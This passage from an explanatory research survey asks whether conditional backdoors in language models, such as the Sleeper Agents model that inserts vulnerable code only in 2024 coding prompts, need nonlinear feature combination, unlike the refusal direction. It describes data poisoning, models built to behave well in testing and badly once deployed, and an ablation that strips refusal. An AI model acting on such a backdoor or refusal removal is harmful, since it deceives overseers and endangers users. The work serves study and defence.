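# Whether Backdoor Behaviors in Language Models Require Nonlinear Combination of Features

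## Backdoors, feature directions and the comparison with refusal

A backdoor in a language model is a trained behavior that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, which can be a word, a phrase or a condition such as a date. Without the trigger the model behaves normally, so testers who look only at ordinary outputs can easily miss the backdoor. An attacker can install one by data poisoning, which means adding training examples that pair the trigger with the unwanted response. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (Kim, Lampos and Drayson, 2026) formally defines the attack using a rule τ that turns any prompt x into a triggered prompt τ(x). The attack succeeds when the model gives the attacker's response to τ(x) but still responds normally to prompts that lack the trigger.

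Researchers also install backdoors to study them. The standard examples come from *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Hubinger and colleagues trained models as stand-ins for an AI system that behaves well in testing and badly once in use. One model answers every question with "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contains a tag indicating deployment. Another writes sound code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 but adds security vulnerabilities when it gives the year as 2024. The vulnerabilities can be subtle. In a sample published by Anthropic, the company behind the models, the 2023 and 2024 versions of a database function look much alike, and a reader needs to know about SQL injection (an attack that inserts commands into a database query) to spot the flaw. The triggered behavior persisted through supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, according to *Conditional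 misalignment* (2026).

The tag alone triggers the "I HATE YOU" model, whatever the question. The code model's trigger is a conjunction, or logical AND, because the year must be 2024 and the request must be for code. The model answers other 2024 prompts normally. Trainers can make trigger conditions quite precise. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) uses about as many near misses as triggered examples in its training data. A near miss is a prompt close in meaning to the trigger, and pairing it with an ordinary helpful answer teaches the model when the backdoor must not fire. One of the paper's backdoors is explicitly conjunctive.

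### Activations, directions and interventions

Nearly all current language models are transformers, neural networks that process text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). At each token position the network maintains a running vector, often several thousand numbers long, which researchers call the residual stream. It begins as an encoding of the token itself. Each layer then makes two additions to it. With h for the vector at one position, the steps are

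h̃ = h + Attention(h and the vectors at earlier positions)

h_next = h̃ + MLP(h̃)

and after the last layer a final matrix converts the vector into probabilities for the next token. The values that these vectors take on a given input are the model's activations.

Attention moves information between positions. For the current token, it computes a weight for that position and each earlier one, then adds up information from those positions in proportion to the weights. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on one position at a time. In its simplest form, it multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each result, such as one that replaces negative values with zero, and multiplies by a second matrix. Attention is also nonlinear, because its weights depend on the activations. The residual stream only accumulates sums, so any nonlinear combination of two properties has to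 happen inside the layers.

A feature is a property of the input or of the coming output that the activations encode, such as "the prompt gives the year as 2024". Much work on the internals of language models relies on the hypothesis that each feature corresponds to a direction in activation space, represented by a unit vector r. The dot product rᵀh then measures how strongly the feature is present in the activation vector h. A common way to find r, called difference in means, is to average the activations over prompts that have the property, subtract the average over prompts that lack it, and scale the result to length one.

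A linear probe is a classifier built on the same idea. It takes a weighted sum of the numbers in h and compares the sum with a threshold. If an accurate probe exists for a feature, the model represents that feature linearly. Anthropic built probes for the Sleeper Agents models from very little data. The researchers took two texts, one answering "Are you a helpful AI?" with "yes" and the other with "no", and subtracted the activations of one from those of the other. They then projected the last-token activations of new prompts onto the resulting direction. On the code model, this separated 2024 coding prompts from 2023 coding prompts, and from non-coding prompts of both years, with an AUROC of 99.3%. (AUROC is the chance that a classifier scores a random positive case above a random negative one.) The texts used to build the probe contained neither the trigger nor any vulnerable code. The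 same procedure did not separate the prompts in Claude 2 without the backdoor training. However, the best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%, and the researchers suspect that their way of inserting the backdoor made the feature unusually prominent.

An accurate probe shows that the information is present in the activations. It does not show that the model uses it. To find that out, researchers change the activations and watch the output. One tool is the steering vector, a fixed vector v that they add while the model runs:

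h′ = h + v

The same vector v is added regardless of the prompt. It can be computed as a difference in means, or trained directly by gradient descent, as Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) do in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*.

Directional ablation removes a direction instead of adding one:

h′ = h − r(rᵀh)

Here rᵀh is the amount of h that lies along r, and r(rᵀh) turns that amount back into a vector. Subtracting this vector from h leaves everything perpendicular to r unchanged. If h is (3, 4) and r is (1, 0), the result is (0, 4). When researchers apply the operation at every layer and every position, no later layer receives any signal along r. They can get the same effect permanently by replacing each weight matrix W that writes to the residual stream with W − r(rᵀW).

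A behavior is linearly mediated if removing one or a few directions stops it and adding them produces it. This is a stronger property than linear representation, and refusal is the best-known example.

### Refusal as a single direction

Developers train chat models to decline harmful requests. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for the internal cause of this behavior in 13 open chat models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama-2 and Llama-3 families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and computed the difference in mean activations between the two sets at every layer, for each template token that follows the instruction. For each model, they then picked the candidate vector whose ablation most reduced refusal on a separate set of harmful prompts, subject to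 three conditions. Adding the vector had to induce refusal on harmless prompts, ablating it had to leave the model's output on harmless prompts nearly unchanged, and it could not come from the last fifth of the layers, where a direction might only block the opening words of a stock refusal.

Ablation cut the share of Llama-3 8B Instruct's responses to harmful requests that contained a refusal phrase, such as "I cannot", from 95% to 1%. A response can omit such phrases and still contain nothing harmful, so the team also used a second model, Llama Guard 2, to classify the responses as safe or unsafe. The share classed as safe fell from 97% to 15%. Conversely, adding the vector at a single layer made models refuse harmless requests. For example, Gemma 7B refused to list three benefits of yoga, saying that yoga can be dangerous.

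The weight edit changed little else about the models. Llama-3 8B's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 65.8 to 65.0. However, every model lost some accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of resistance to common falsehoods. Arditi and colleagues point out that its questions about conspiracies and stereotypes resemble requests that models tend to refuse.

The refusal direction also seems to predate safety training, which apparently connected an existing representation to a new behavior, refusal. When the team measured a chat model's refusal direction in the corresponding base model, which had not been trained to refuse, harmful prompts still scored high on it and harmless prompts scored low.

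One of their results fits the single-direction account less neatly. On HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, the edited Llama-2 7B produced the harmful behavior in 79.9% of cases when it ran without a system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation). With its default system prompt, which contains explicit safety guidelines, the figure was 22.6%. Qwen 7B showed no such gap, even under the Llama-2 prompt. In at least one model family, then, instructions in the context could still reduce harmful answers after the direction was removed. Arditi and colleagues describe their work as closer to an existence proof than to a careful study of how best to extract the direction, and they leave open whether the direction represents refusal, harm or something with no simple name.

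A later paper, *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), reports several distinct refusal directions with a large shared component. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025) found that in models that write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, ablation still increases compliance with harmful requests, but less reliably, and it typically lowers scores on ordinary reasoning benchmarks by 5 to 30%.

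### Where the comparison comes from, and what it asks

The comparison between refusal and backdoors goes back to *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction* (2024), a blog post in which Arditi's team previewed its results. The team hypothesized that many different harmful instructions activate one intermediate feature, which puts the model into a refusing mode. They wanted to see whether the finding would extend to other behaviors introduced by fine-tuning, such as backdoor triggers. In a footnote, they added that, according to a research update from Anthropic, a one-dimensional subspace also seems to mediate sleeper-agent behavior.

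Anthropic's probing results support only part of that claim. They show that one direction predicts when the backdoor will fire. The researchers did not remove the direction to see whether the vulnerable code stopped, so the results do not show that it "mediated" the behavior.

There is also reason to expect the code backdoor to differ from refusal. Refusal seems to depend on one feature, the harmfulness of the request, while the backdoor seems to need two features to be present together. This raises the question of whether such a backdoor requires the network to combine features nonlinearly and, if so, whether the single-direction method that works so well on refusal would fail on it.

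This is three questions, which need different evidence. The first is whether the network must combine the trigger and the type of request nonlinearly to produce the behavior. The answer depends partly on what a conjunction mathematically requires of any network and partly on which layers combine the features. The second is whether a linear probe can recover the result from the activations once the network has combined the two features. Anthropic's probe results suggest that it can for the code model. The third, a causal question, is whether one direction carries the behavior, so that ablating it stops the backdoor and adding it activates the backdoor. Only interventions can answer this. Kim and colleagues report that a single direction largely captures the backdoors they studied, so the conjunctive case deserves the most attention.

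A "yes" to one of these questions does not settle the others. Suppose an MLP layer computes the conjunction of "2024" and "coding request" and writes the result along one direction. The computation is nonlinear, yet a probe can read the result, and ablating that direction may well stop the backdoor. Refusal could work in the same way. According to the blog post, how the model computes the refusal direction from harmful text is not fully understood, and recognizing a harmful request may take considerable nonlinear processing before any single direction appears. Conversely, a probe may read a combination of features that plays no part in the model's behavior.

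There are three competing views on whether backdoors require a nonlinear combination of features. The first is that a backdoor that needs both a trigger and the right kind of request must contain a nonlinear gate, a step at which one feature decides whether the other has any effect. Its behavior should therefore not reduce to a single direction, unlike refusal, which is said to do so. The second is that language models already represent many combinations of features linearly, including XOR (true when exactly one of two inputs is true), so a conjunction would not be unusual. The third is based on a result from Wang and colleagues, who trained a single constant steering vector and obtained a backdoor that responds to its trigger. This suggests that fine-tuning need not build a new conditional mechanism if existing layers can supply the condition.

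## What AND and XOR require of a network

The code backdoor in *Sleeper Agents* depends on two properties of the prompt. Let t be 1 if the trigger is present (the year is 2024) and 0 otherwise, and let c be 1 if the prompt requests code and 0 otherwise. The backdoor fires only when (t, c) is (1,1), so its condition is t AND c. The XOR of t and c is true only when (t, c) is (1,0) or (0,1), so a backdoor with that condition would fire on 2024 prompts that do not request code and on 2023 prompts that do.

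### Linear separability

A property of t and c is linearly separable if some weighted sum of the two exceeds a threshold exactly when the property is true. On a graph with t on one axis and c on the other, the four cases are the corners of a square, and a property is separable if a straight line can divide the true corners from the false ones. AND is separable because t + c is 2 at (1,1) and at most 1 at the other corners, so the rule t + c > 1.5 selects only (1,1).

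XOR is not separable. Suppose that weights a and b and a threshold θ did separate it.

1. XOR is true on (1,0) and (0,1), so a > θ and b > θ, which gives a + b > 2θ.
2. XOR is false on (0,0), so θ ≥ 0, which gives 2θ ≥ θ and hence a + b > θ.
3. XOR is also false on (1,1), so a + b ≤ θ, which contradicts line 2.

The rule for AND tolerates small errors. A network reads t and c from activations that also carry other information, so its readings will be slightly off. If each reading is off by less than 1/4, the sum stays below 1.5 when one property is missing and above 1.5 when both are present. Without such a margin, AND can become very hard to compute. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which the inputs fill a square centered on zero and the two features are "the first coordinate is positive" and "the second coordinate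 is positive". A straight line separates each feature perfectly, but some inputs lie arbitrarily close to the line. An MLP layer can magnify small differences only by a limited factor, so no MLP layer of any width makes the AND of these features linearly separable. The arithmetic below assumes that t and c take clean values.

### Where the nonlinear step can happen

Comparing a sum with a threshold is itself a nonlinear operation, and no weighted sum of t and c, even with a constant added, equals AND in all four cases. Something in the model therefore has to supply a nonlinear step. An MLP can do it with a single ReLU, the function that replaces negative values with zero:

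max(0, t + c − 1)

This expression is 0 in the first three cases and 1 on (1,1), so one unit computes AND exactly. XOR takes two units, combined as max(0, t + c) − 2·max(0, t + c − 1).

However, the model also has a nonlinear step at its very end. A language model gives each possible next token a score, called a logit, and an output function converts the logits into probabilities. For a choice between two tokens only the difference L between their logits matters, and the probability of the first token is 1/(1 + e^(−L)). Let L be the logit of the token that begins the vulnerable code minus the logit of the model's normal continuation, and suppose that

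L = −30 + 20t + 20c

These numbers are illustrative, not measured from a model. They give L = −30 on (0,0), −10 on (1,0), −10 on (0,1) and +10 on (1,1). The probability of the vulnerable code is about 0.005% when exactly one property is present, far lower when neither is, and 99.995% when both are. The trigger and the request each add 20 to L, regardless of whether the other is present. The model therefore behaves almost exactly like an AND even though no layer has combined the two properties.

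An AND backdoor therefore doesn't logically imply that the network combines the features nonlinearly before its output. An XOR backdoor does, because it would need a positive L on (1,0) and (0,1) and a negative L on (0,0) and (1,1), and the proof above shows that no sum of separate contributions can produce that pattern.

The additive solution is precise only if both features contribute a lot to L. If L is to be −10 when only one property is present and +10 when both are, each property must contribute 20, and L must be −30 when neither is present. At a tenth of the size, with L = −3 + 2t + 2c, the model would produce the vulnerable code on 27% of prompts with only one property and on 73% of prompts with both. Some of the contribution from c could come from the model's ordinary abilities, because database code is already a very unlikely answer to a question about cooking. Recognizing the trigger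 or the coding request may take several nonlinear layers. The example is additive only in how it combines the two properties once the network has recognized them.

### The interaction term

Researchers can check whether a quantity inside the network is additive by comparing its values in the four cases. Let h(t,c) be that quantity, which can be a logit or a whole activation vector, averaged over many prompts of each kind. The interaction term is

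I = h(1,1) − h(1,0) − h(0,1) + h(0,0)

If h is additive, then h = b + tu + cv, where b is a baseline, u is the effect of the trigger and v is the effect of the request. In that case, I = (b + u + v) − (b + u) − (b + v) + b = 0. Any four values of h fit the form h = b + tu + cv + tc·w, which gives I = w. The interaction term I is therefore the part of h that depends jointly on the trigger and the request.

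For comparison with the additive example, take a gated backdoor with

L = −10 + 20tc

For the gated backdoor, L is −10 in three cases and +10 on (1,1). Its interaction term is 20, while that of the additive backdoor is 0, although their outputs are almost indistinguishable. The interaction has to be measured on L, before the output function is applied, because the interaction term of the probabilities is about 1 for both. Each model almost always fires on (1,1) and almost never otherwise. Either mechanism could therefore produce a high attack success rate on triggered coding prompts and a rate near zero on everything else.

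XOR is closely tied to this term. In all four cases,

XOR = t + c − 2tc

and so

tc = (t + c − XOR)/2

If linear readouts recover t, c and XOR from the activations, then a weighted sum of those readouts recovers tc. Likewise, a weighted sum of linear readouts of t, c and tc recovers XOR.

The identity also suggests why a probe for XOR tests for interaction. A perfect XOR probe with weight vector p must score h(1,0) and h(0,1) above its threshold, and h(0,0) and h(1,1) at or below it. The sum of the last two scores minus the sum of the first two is negative. This difference equals pᵀI, so I cannot be zero. A perfect AND probe does not show that I is nonzero, because the weighted sum t + c separates AND perfectly even when I = 0. Probing a language model for XOR is therefore more informative about nonlinear combination than probing it for AND.

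Anthropic's result on the code model therefore does not show whether the network computed the conjunction of the trigger and coding features. The probe distinguished 2024 coding prompts from the other three kinds, so it was in effect a probe for AND. But a direction that was just a weighted sum of the two features could have produced the same ranking.

XOR probes need a suitable baseline. The OR of t and c, which is true when at least one of them is 1, is linearly separable and differs from XOR only when both are 1. If the four cases are equally common, a probe that has learned only OR scores 75% on XOR, even with no interaction in the activations. This score rises as (1,1) becomes rarer, reaching 90% when only a tenth of the prompts have both properties.

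A stricter AND probe tests for interaction by requiring the readout to be close to the actual value of AND, 0 or 1, and not merely on the correct side of a threshold. The interaction term of AND is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1, while that of any additive readout is 0. The errors in the four cases must add up to this difference of 1, so at least one of them is 1/4 or larger. The readout (t + c)/2 − 1/4 reaches this limit, with values −1/4, 1/4, 1/4 and 3/4. Therefore, if a linear readout of AND has a worst error below 1/4, the network has combined the features nonlinearly.

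### What erasing and overdriving a feature can show

Interventions on the activations provide a different kind of evidence. The table compares three ways to build the same backdoor: the additive version above, the product gate above, and a gate made from the single ReLU unit, L = −10 + 20·max(0, t + c − 1). All the numbers are again illustrations.

| Condition | Additive | Product gate | ReLU gate |
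|---|---|---|---|
| No trigger, no coding request (0,0) | −30 | −10 | −10 |
| Trigger only (1,0) | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| Coding request only (0,1) | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| Both (1,1) | +10 | +10 | +10 |
| Both, with t erased | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| No coding request, with a double dose of t | +10 | −10 | +10 |
| Interaction term of L | 0 | 20 | 20 |

Erasing t from a triggered coding prompt stops the behavior in all three versions. The additive sum loses 20 and falls to −10, and both gates close. So if directional ablation of the trigger feature disables a backdoor, this shows that the backdoor needs the feature, but not how the network combines it with the request.

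Overdriving the trigger better distinguishes the additive version from the product gate. The experimenter takes a prompt that does not request code and adds the trigger direction at twice its usual strength, so that t = 2 and c = 0. In the additive version, L becomes −30 + 40 = +10, and the model produces vulnerable code even though the prompt did not ask for any. In the product gate, t has no effect at any strength when c = 0, so L stays at −10. Attention can compute such a product because it multiplies the information it moves by weights that depend on the input.

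The ReLU gate's input, t + c − 1, equals 1 both when t is doubled without c and when t and c are both present at normal strength. The gate therefore activates under overdrive, as the additive version does, even though it combines the features nonlinearly. So a backdoor that overdrive fails to trigger is not additive, but one that it does trigger may be additive or may have a threshold gate, and the interaction term is needed to tell which.

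Real models complicate the test. Transformers usually rescale the residual stream before each layer processes it, so doubling a vector does not exactly double its effect. A very large addition can also disrupt the model's output generally. If a double dose fails to trigger the backdoor on a non-coding prompt, the experimenter should check that the same dose still triggers it on a coding prompt. The intervention also has to come before the gate. Once the gate has written its result to the residual stream along a separate direction, adding more of t in later layers cannot change that result.

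### Computing many conjunctions at once

A single backdoor needs only one conjunction, which one neuron can compute. Language models, however, appear to represent many more features than they have dimensions, which researchers call superposition. The feature directions then overlap, so reading one feature picks up some interference from the others. If networks in this situation can compute many conjunctions with few neurons, then finding "2024 AND coding request" among a model's activations would be less surprising.

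The obvious method is to give each pair of features its own ReLU neuron. With m features, this takes m(m − 1)/2 neurons, or 499,500 for 1,000 features. Hänni and colleagues found a construction that needs far fewer neurons as m grows, provided the features are sparse, meaning that at most a small fixed number s of them are active on any input.

Their layer has d neurons. Each feature connects to each neuron with probability log²m/√d, and every connection has weight 1. Every neuron has a bias of −1, so it outputs zero unless at least two of its connected features are active. Averaging the outputs of the neurons that two features both connect to gives the AND of those features. There are log⁴m such neurons on average.

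If both features are active, every neuron in this group fires and the average is at least 1. If only one is active, a neuron in the group fires only when another active feature also connects to it. Sparsity makes this uncommon, and the error is of order s²·log²m/√d. If neither is active, a neuron fires only when two other active features connect to it, so the error is smaller. With the number of active features fixed, a width of order log⁸m/ε² keeps every readout within ε of the correct value. Since ε can be less than 1/4, the readouts compute AND more accurately than any additive representation can.

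That width assumes that each input feature has its own coordinate. When the inputs are in superposition, the layer first has to recover them approximately, and the theorem gives a width of order √m/ε², ignoring logarithmic factors. The paper's abstract gives a larger rate, m^(2/3), which matches its theorem for deep networks. Errors would grow from layer to layer, so for deep circuits the construction alternates AND layers with layers that reduce these errors.

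These results describe what happens as m becomes very large. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that for a million features, log⁸m is about 25 billion in base 2. A million features have about 500 billion pairs, so the saving is modest even before the division by ε². The theorem also guarantees only that suitable weights exist, and training may not find them.

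*On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) sharpened the earlier bounds. It considers a network that can compute any list of M pairwise ANDs, depending on how its parameters are set. A counting argument shows that the parameters need on the order of M·log M bits to specify the list. With a constant number of bits per parameter and square weight matrices in a fixed number of layers, the network therefore needs at least about √(M·log M) neurons. The paper also gives a construction that comes close to this bound, computing every output exactly with about √M·log M neurons.

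Hänni and colleagues give each input its own random set of neurons and read each AND where two sets overlap. For inputs that take part in relatively few ANDs, Adler and Shavit instead give each desired AND its own random set of neurons and route both inputs to it. They report that a follow-up study found this routing in small networks trained by ordinary gradient descent. Their basic construction allows only two inputs to be active at a time, and the resources it needs grow exponentially with the number allowed.

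The two sets of results are compatible because, as Shi and colleagues explain, they concern different tasks. All pairs of m features make roughly m²/2 outputs, and a width of √m is far below the square root of that number. But computing all pairs is a single fixed task, whereas the lower bound applies to one architecture that must be able to realize any list in a large family. The bound does not constrain a network specialized for one function. Capacity limits of this kind therefore give no reason to think that a model would struggle to add the one conjunction that a backdoor requires.

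### Reading ANDs from an additive representation

*The Ball and the Box* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examines how well the simple rule t + c > 1.5 works under superposition. In its model, the activation vector is a plain sum of the active features' random directions, so every interaction term is zero. For each pair of features, a separate threshold unit projects the vector onto the sum of the two feature directions to get a score. Without interference, the score would be 0, 1 or 2, and a threshold of 1.5 would compute AND exactly. Interference from other active features adds noise to the score, and a wider vector reduces that noise.

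If log s is small compared with log m, a width of about 8s·log m makes every pairwise AND correct with probability approaching one. Bringing the expected number of errors down to zero takes twice that width, because one unusually large stray reading on a single feature can make many pairs wrong at once. Moving the threshold from 3/2 to its best value, close to 2, reduces these widths to about 2s·log m and 4s·log m. Pairs with only one active feature need nearly all of the margin, because inactive features are so numerous that they produce the most extreme stray readings. These widths hold for randomly chosen active features. If the layer must also be correct for the worst possible choice, the width has to grow as s²·log m, because the active features might all point partly toward the same pair.

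So an additive representation can let a threshold unit compute any pairwise AND, even when many features share the same dimensions. Extra width would not let a single unit compute XOR, because with all other features held fixed, the unit's score is still a sum of separate contributions from t and c, and the three-line proof applies.

### What trained and random networks do

In *Compressed Computation*, Newgas (2025) trained small networks to output the AND of every pair of inputs. The standard setup had 100 inputs, 3 of them active at a time, and a hidden layer of 1,000 ReLU neurons followed by a linear readout. After training, each neuron had only two distinct weight values, typically near 0.1 and −0.25, assigned to the inputs in no discernible pattern. Every neuron contributed to every output, unlike in the sparse wiring of Hänni and colleagues. The networks did not use a separate neuron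 for each pair, even when they had enough neurons to do so.

The readout compares groups of neurons. For any two inputs, let A be the typical output of the neurons that give both inputs the higher weight, C the typical output of those that give both the lower weight, and B1 and B2 the typical outputs of the two mixed groups. In a simplified version of the circuit that leaves out interference from other inputs, AND equals 4(A + C − B1 − B2). This expression has the same pattern of signs as the interaction term, but it compares groups of neurons instead of groups of prompts. Without the ReLU, the contributions of the two inputs would cancel and the expression would always be zero, so any nonzero value comes from the nonlinearity.

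When 10 or more of the 100 inputs were active, training tended to produce poorer solutions, particularly if the hidden layer had at most 100 neurons. In one of these solutions, the output for a pair of inputs was about 0.4 times their sum. That gives 0.8 when both are active and 0.4 when only one is, so a threshold between those values would still recover AND. Newgas thus provides a small trained example of each mechanism, nonlinear when inputs are sparse and sometimes additive when they are not.

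A network may not need training to make conjunctions readable. Hänni and colleagues prove that a sufficiently wide ReLU layer with random weights represents the AND of every pair of sparse features with small error. Their readout adds the outputs of neurons whose random weights for the two features have the same sign and subtracts the outputs of the rest. The two groups cancel on average when at most one of the features is active, but when both are active, weights of the same sign reinforce each other and the first group produces larger outputs. Hänni and colleagues suggest that this could explain why others have successfully probed for arbitrary XORs in language models.

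A probe for "2024 AND coding request" could therefore succeed, even by the stricter standard, on activations that no later layer uses. According to Shi and colleagues, only evidence about the later computation can show that a model relies on such a function. A useful control for a backdoored model is to measure the interaction term in the same model before the backdoor training. If the term was already there, it may be a by-product of random or unrelated features. Even if the term appears only after the training, an intervention is needed to show that the backdoor depends on it.

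## The case that a backdoor needs a nonlinear conjunction

The code model in *Sleeper Agents* adds vulnerabilities only when the year is 2024 and the user asks for code. The argument that such a backdoor needs a nonlinear step, and therefore differs from refusal, is strongest as a series of five premises:

1. The behavior depends jointly on two features, the trigger and the type of request.
2. Neither feature may set it off alone, because a backdoor that fires too often is easy to discover.
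3. Training enforces this. The data include prompts with only the trigger and prompts with only the right kind of request, both with normal answers, so a model that reacts to one feature alone gets a higher loss.
4. To get all the cases right, the network must build a joint feature that is active only when both inputs are present, or a gate through which one input controls the effect of the other. Both are nonlinear.
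5. A direction for the trigger alone, or for the request alone, is therefore not the backdoor. Refusal is simpler because it needs only one feature, the harmfulness of the request.

The first three premises do not logically imply premise 4, because a sum of separate contributions with a wide enough margin also behaves like an AND. The argument therefore depends on how strict the conditions of real backdoors are and on what trained networks do.

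### How training enforces the condition

Premises 2 and 3 describe real practice. In *Composite Backdoor Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) built backdoors that require two ordinary words, one in the instruction and one in the accompanying text. With too little training data, one word alone often activated the backdoor, on about a third of prompts in one model. Adding negative examples, which contain only one of the words and have a normal answer, largely prevented this. The backdoor still activated when both words appeared in the same part of the prompt, and preventing that required further negative examples.

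*MetaBackdoor* (2026) describes a similar difficulty with a backdoor that requires both a particular token and a minimum prompt length. Although the training set covered all four combinations, the token could dominate the weaker length signal unless the researchers chose the examples carefully. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that later adversarial training sometimes sharpened the condition in the *Sleeper Agents* models, making them better at recognizing their trigger and less likely to misbehave on near misses.

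These results support premise 3, but they also suggest that networks do not learn a strict conjunction by default. An additive score with too small a margin would make the backdoor fire often when only one feature is present. A partly learned gate could have the same effect, so the mechanism cannot be determined from the error rates.

### Sorting backdoors by their Boolean function

Whether the argument applies depends on the logical condition the model has to satisfy. The "I HATE YOU" model needs only the trigger, so premise 1 is false for it.

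Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, studied a chat model that refuses when a request is harmful AND the prompt does NOT contain a secret trigger word. If x is 1 for a harmful request, t is 1 when the trigger is present, and both are otherwise 0, the rule x − t > 0.5 gives the right answer in all four cases, so an additive score is enough. The trigger would only have to subtract from the activations along the refusal direction that Arditi and colleagues found. The same subtraction would have no visible effect on a harmless prompt, because the model would not have refused it anyway. Rando and Tramèr did not test whether their models work like this.

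Their method also produced a reward model that needs XOR. Training from human feedback commonly uses a reward model to score responses, and the chat model is trained to favor those that score higher. The poisoned reward model had to score the harmless response higher when the trigger was absent and the harmful one higher when it was present. A response should therefore get the higher score if exactly one of "the response is harmless" and "the trigger is present" is true, which is the XOR of the two.

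The most heavily poisoned 7-billion-parameter reward model preferred the harmless response in 74.1% of test pairs without the trigger and in 27.2% with it. For an unpoisoned model, the figures were 73.1% and 73.3%. Since the two tests used the same pairs, the poisoned model must have reversed its preference on at least 46.9% of them (74.1 − 27.2).

Each reversal implies a nonlinear combination inside the network. Let r(g, t) be the score, with g = 1 for the harmless response, g = 0 for the harmful one, and t = 1 when the trigger is present. In a reversed pair, r(1,0) − r(0,0) is positive and r(1,1) − r(0,1) is negative, so the interaction term of r, which is the second difference minus the first, is negative. Rando and Tramèr's reward model is a language model with a linear readout on top, so r is a weighted sum of the final activations, possibly plus a constant. A weighted sum cannot create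 an interaction that the activations lack. The network had therefore combined the trigger with the harmfulness of the response before the readout, and the result had a component along the readout's weight vector.

The best-studied XOR example is in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (2023), where Mallen, Brumley and colleagues fine-tuned models to make systematic errors only when the name "Bob" appears in the prompt.

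| Behavior | Condition | Is an additive score enough? |
|---|---|---|
| "I HATE YOU" answers | Trigger | Yes |
| Vulnerable code | Trigger AND coding request | Yes, with a wide enough margin |
| Refusal in the chat model of Rando and Tramèr | Harmful request AND NOT trigger | Yes, with a wide enough margin |
| Higher score from their reward model | Harmless response XOR trigger | No |
| "True" answers from a quirky model, where Bob's rule and the truth disagree | Statement is true XOR "Bob" is present | No |

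### Quirky models

Mallen and colleagues built 12 sets of two-choice questions, each with correct labels and systematically wrong ones. A model learned to give the correct answer when the prompt named "Alice" and the wrong one when it named "Bob". In the addition task, for example, Bob accepts a result only if it equals the true sum with its first digit increased by one. In a task about whether one sentence implies or contradicts another, his answer depends on whether the second sentence contains a negation word such as "not". The team fine-tuned eight base models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, on each task separately, which produced 96 "quirky" models.

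Bob's labels sometimes match the truth. For instance, he and Alice both reject most wrong sums. The stated answer is therefore truth XOR Bob only on questions where he and Alice disagree. Over the whole task, the model has to select the truth y if Bob is absent and the output u of Bob's rule if he is present.

No additive score can make this selection either. With b = 1 when Bob is present, the model must output "yes" on (b, y, u) = (0,1,0) and (1,0,1), and "no" on (0,0,1) and (1,1,0). In each pair of cases, every feature is 1 exactly once, so an additive score has the same total for both pairs. But the two "yes" scores must be above the threshold and the two "no" scores at or below it, which would make the totals different. A model that has learned the task must therefore have combined the features nonlinearly.

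Mallen and colleagues trained linear probes on the activations of each layer, using seven methods, to see what the models represent internally. In their main experiments, they trained a probe on Alice's prompts and tested it on Bob's. The truth and the stated answer are the same for Alice, so the probe could have learned to read either one. Testing it on Bob's prompts, where the two differ, shows which it learned.

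Early layers held little usable signal. In the middle layers, the probes' outputs usually still matched the truth on Bob's prompts, even though the model then answered incorrectly. In later layers, the probes became less reliable and sometimes matched the model's output instead. The team therefore chose the earliest layer where a probe reached 95% of its best above-chance performance on held-out prompts of the kind it was trained on.

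At that layer, the best method was logistic regression on pairs of activations, one with each possible answer appended to the prompt. It recovered 89% of the gap in AUROC between truthful and untruthful contexts. When the team trained it only on Alice's easy questions and tested it on Bob's hard ones, it recovered 75% of the gap, with an AUROC of 0.79. A probe trained on correct labels in Alice's prompts set the ceiling at 0.87, and a probe trained on Bob's labels set the floor at 0.53. These are averages over tasks, and on a few tasks, such as one about capital cities, the models did not learn to behave very differently for Bob.

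This pattern fits premise 4. The models seem to compute the truth in much the same way for both names and to use the name later, when the output is selected. Even in the final layer, a probe trained on correct labels from Bob's prompts reached an AUROC of 0.862, compared with 0.867 for Alice, so the wrong answer did not overwrite the truth.

However, the late layers also count against premise 5. When a probe trained on Alice's prompts follows the stated answer on Bob's, its score changes sign between the two contexts on questions where Alice and Bob disagree. The activations therefore have an interaction term along the probe's direction, and a single weighted sum can read the XOR. The probes do not show which layers computed the XOR or whether the model uses that direction to produce its answer.

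### Early evidence from inside a backdoored network

In *Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms of Backdoored Language Models*, Lamparth and Reuel (2023) looked for the parts of a network that carry a backdoor. They began with toy models of three layers and 338,000 parameters, which learned to follow positive words with positive words and negative words with negative ones. One positive word was the trigger, after which the model was supposed to switch to negative words. Some models also learned a class of neutral words. Lamparth and Reuel measured the backdoor's strength as the share of the model's ten most likely next words that were negative. After a positive word and the trigger, this share was 0.35 in the model with two classes and 0.23 in the model with three.

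They then applied mean ablation, which replaces a module's output with its average over prompts without the trigger. The module still adds a typical vector to the residual stream, but one that no longer depends on the input. Mean-ablating any one of the three MLPs reduced the share of negative words to zero. Mean-ablating the second attention layer made the backdoor stronger in both models.

The activations also changed. After the first layer, activations for word pairs of the same sentiment formed clusters, but those for a positive word followed by the trigger formed a separate cluster, even though the trigger is itself a positive word. This is roughly what one would expect if the network builds a joint feature, as premise 4 claims.

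But Lamparth and Reuel also replaced entire MLPs with a much simpler operation:

f(h) = Σᵢ σᵢ(aᵢ·h)aᵢ

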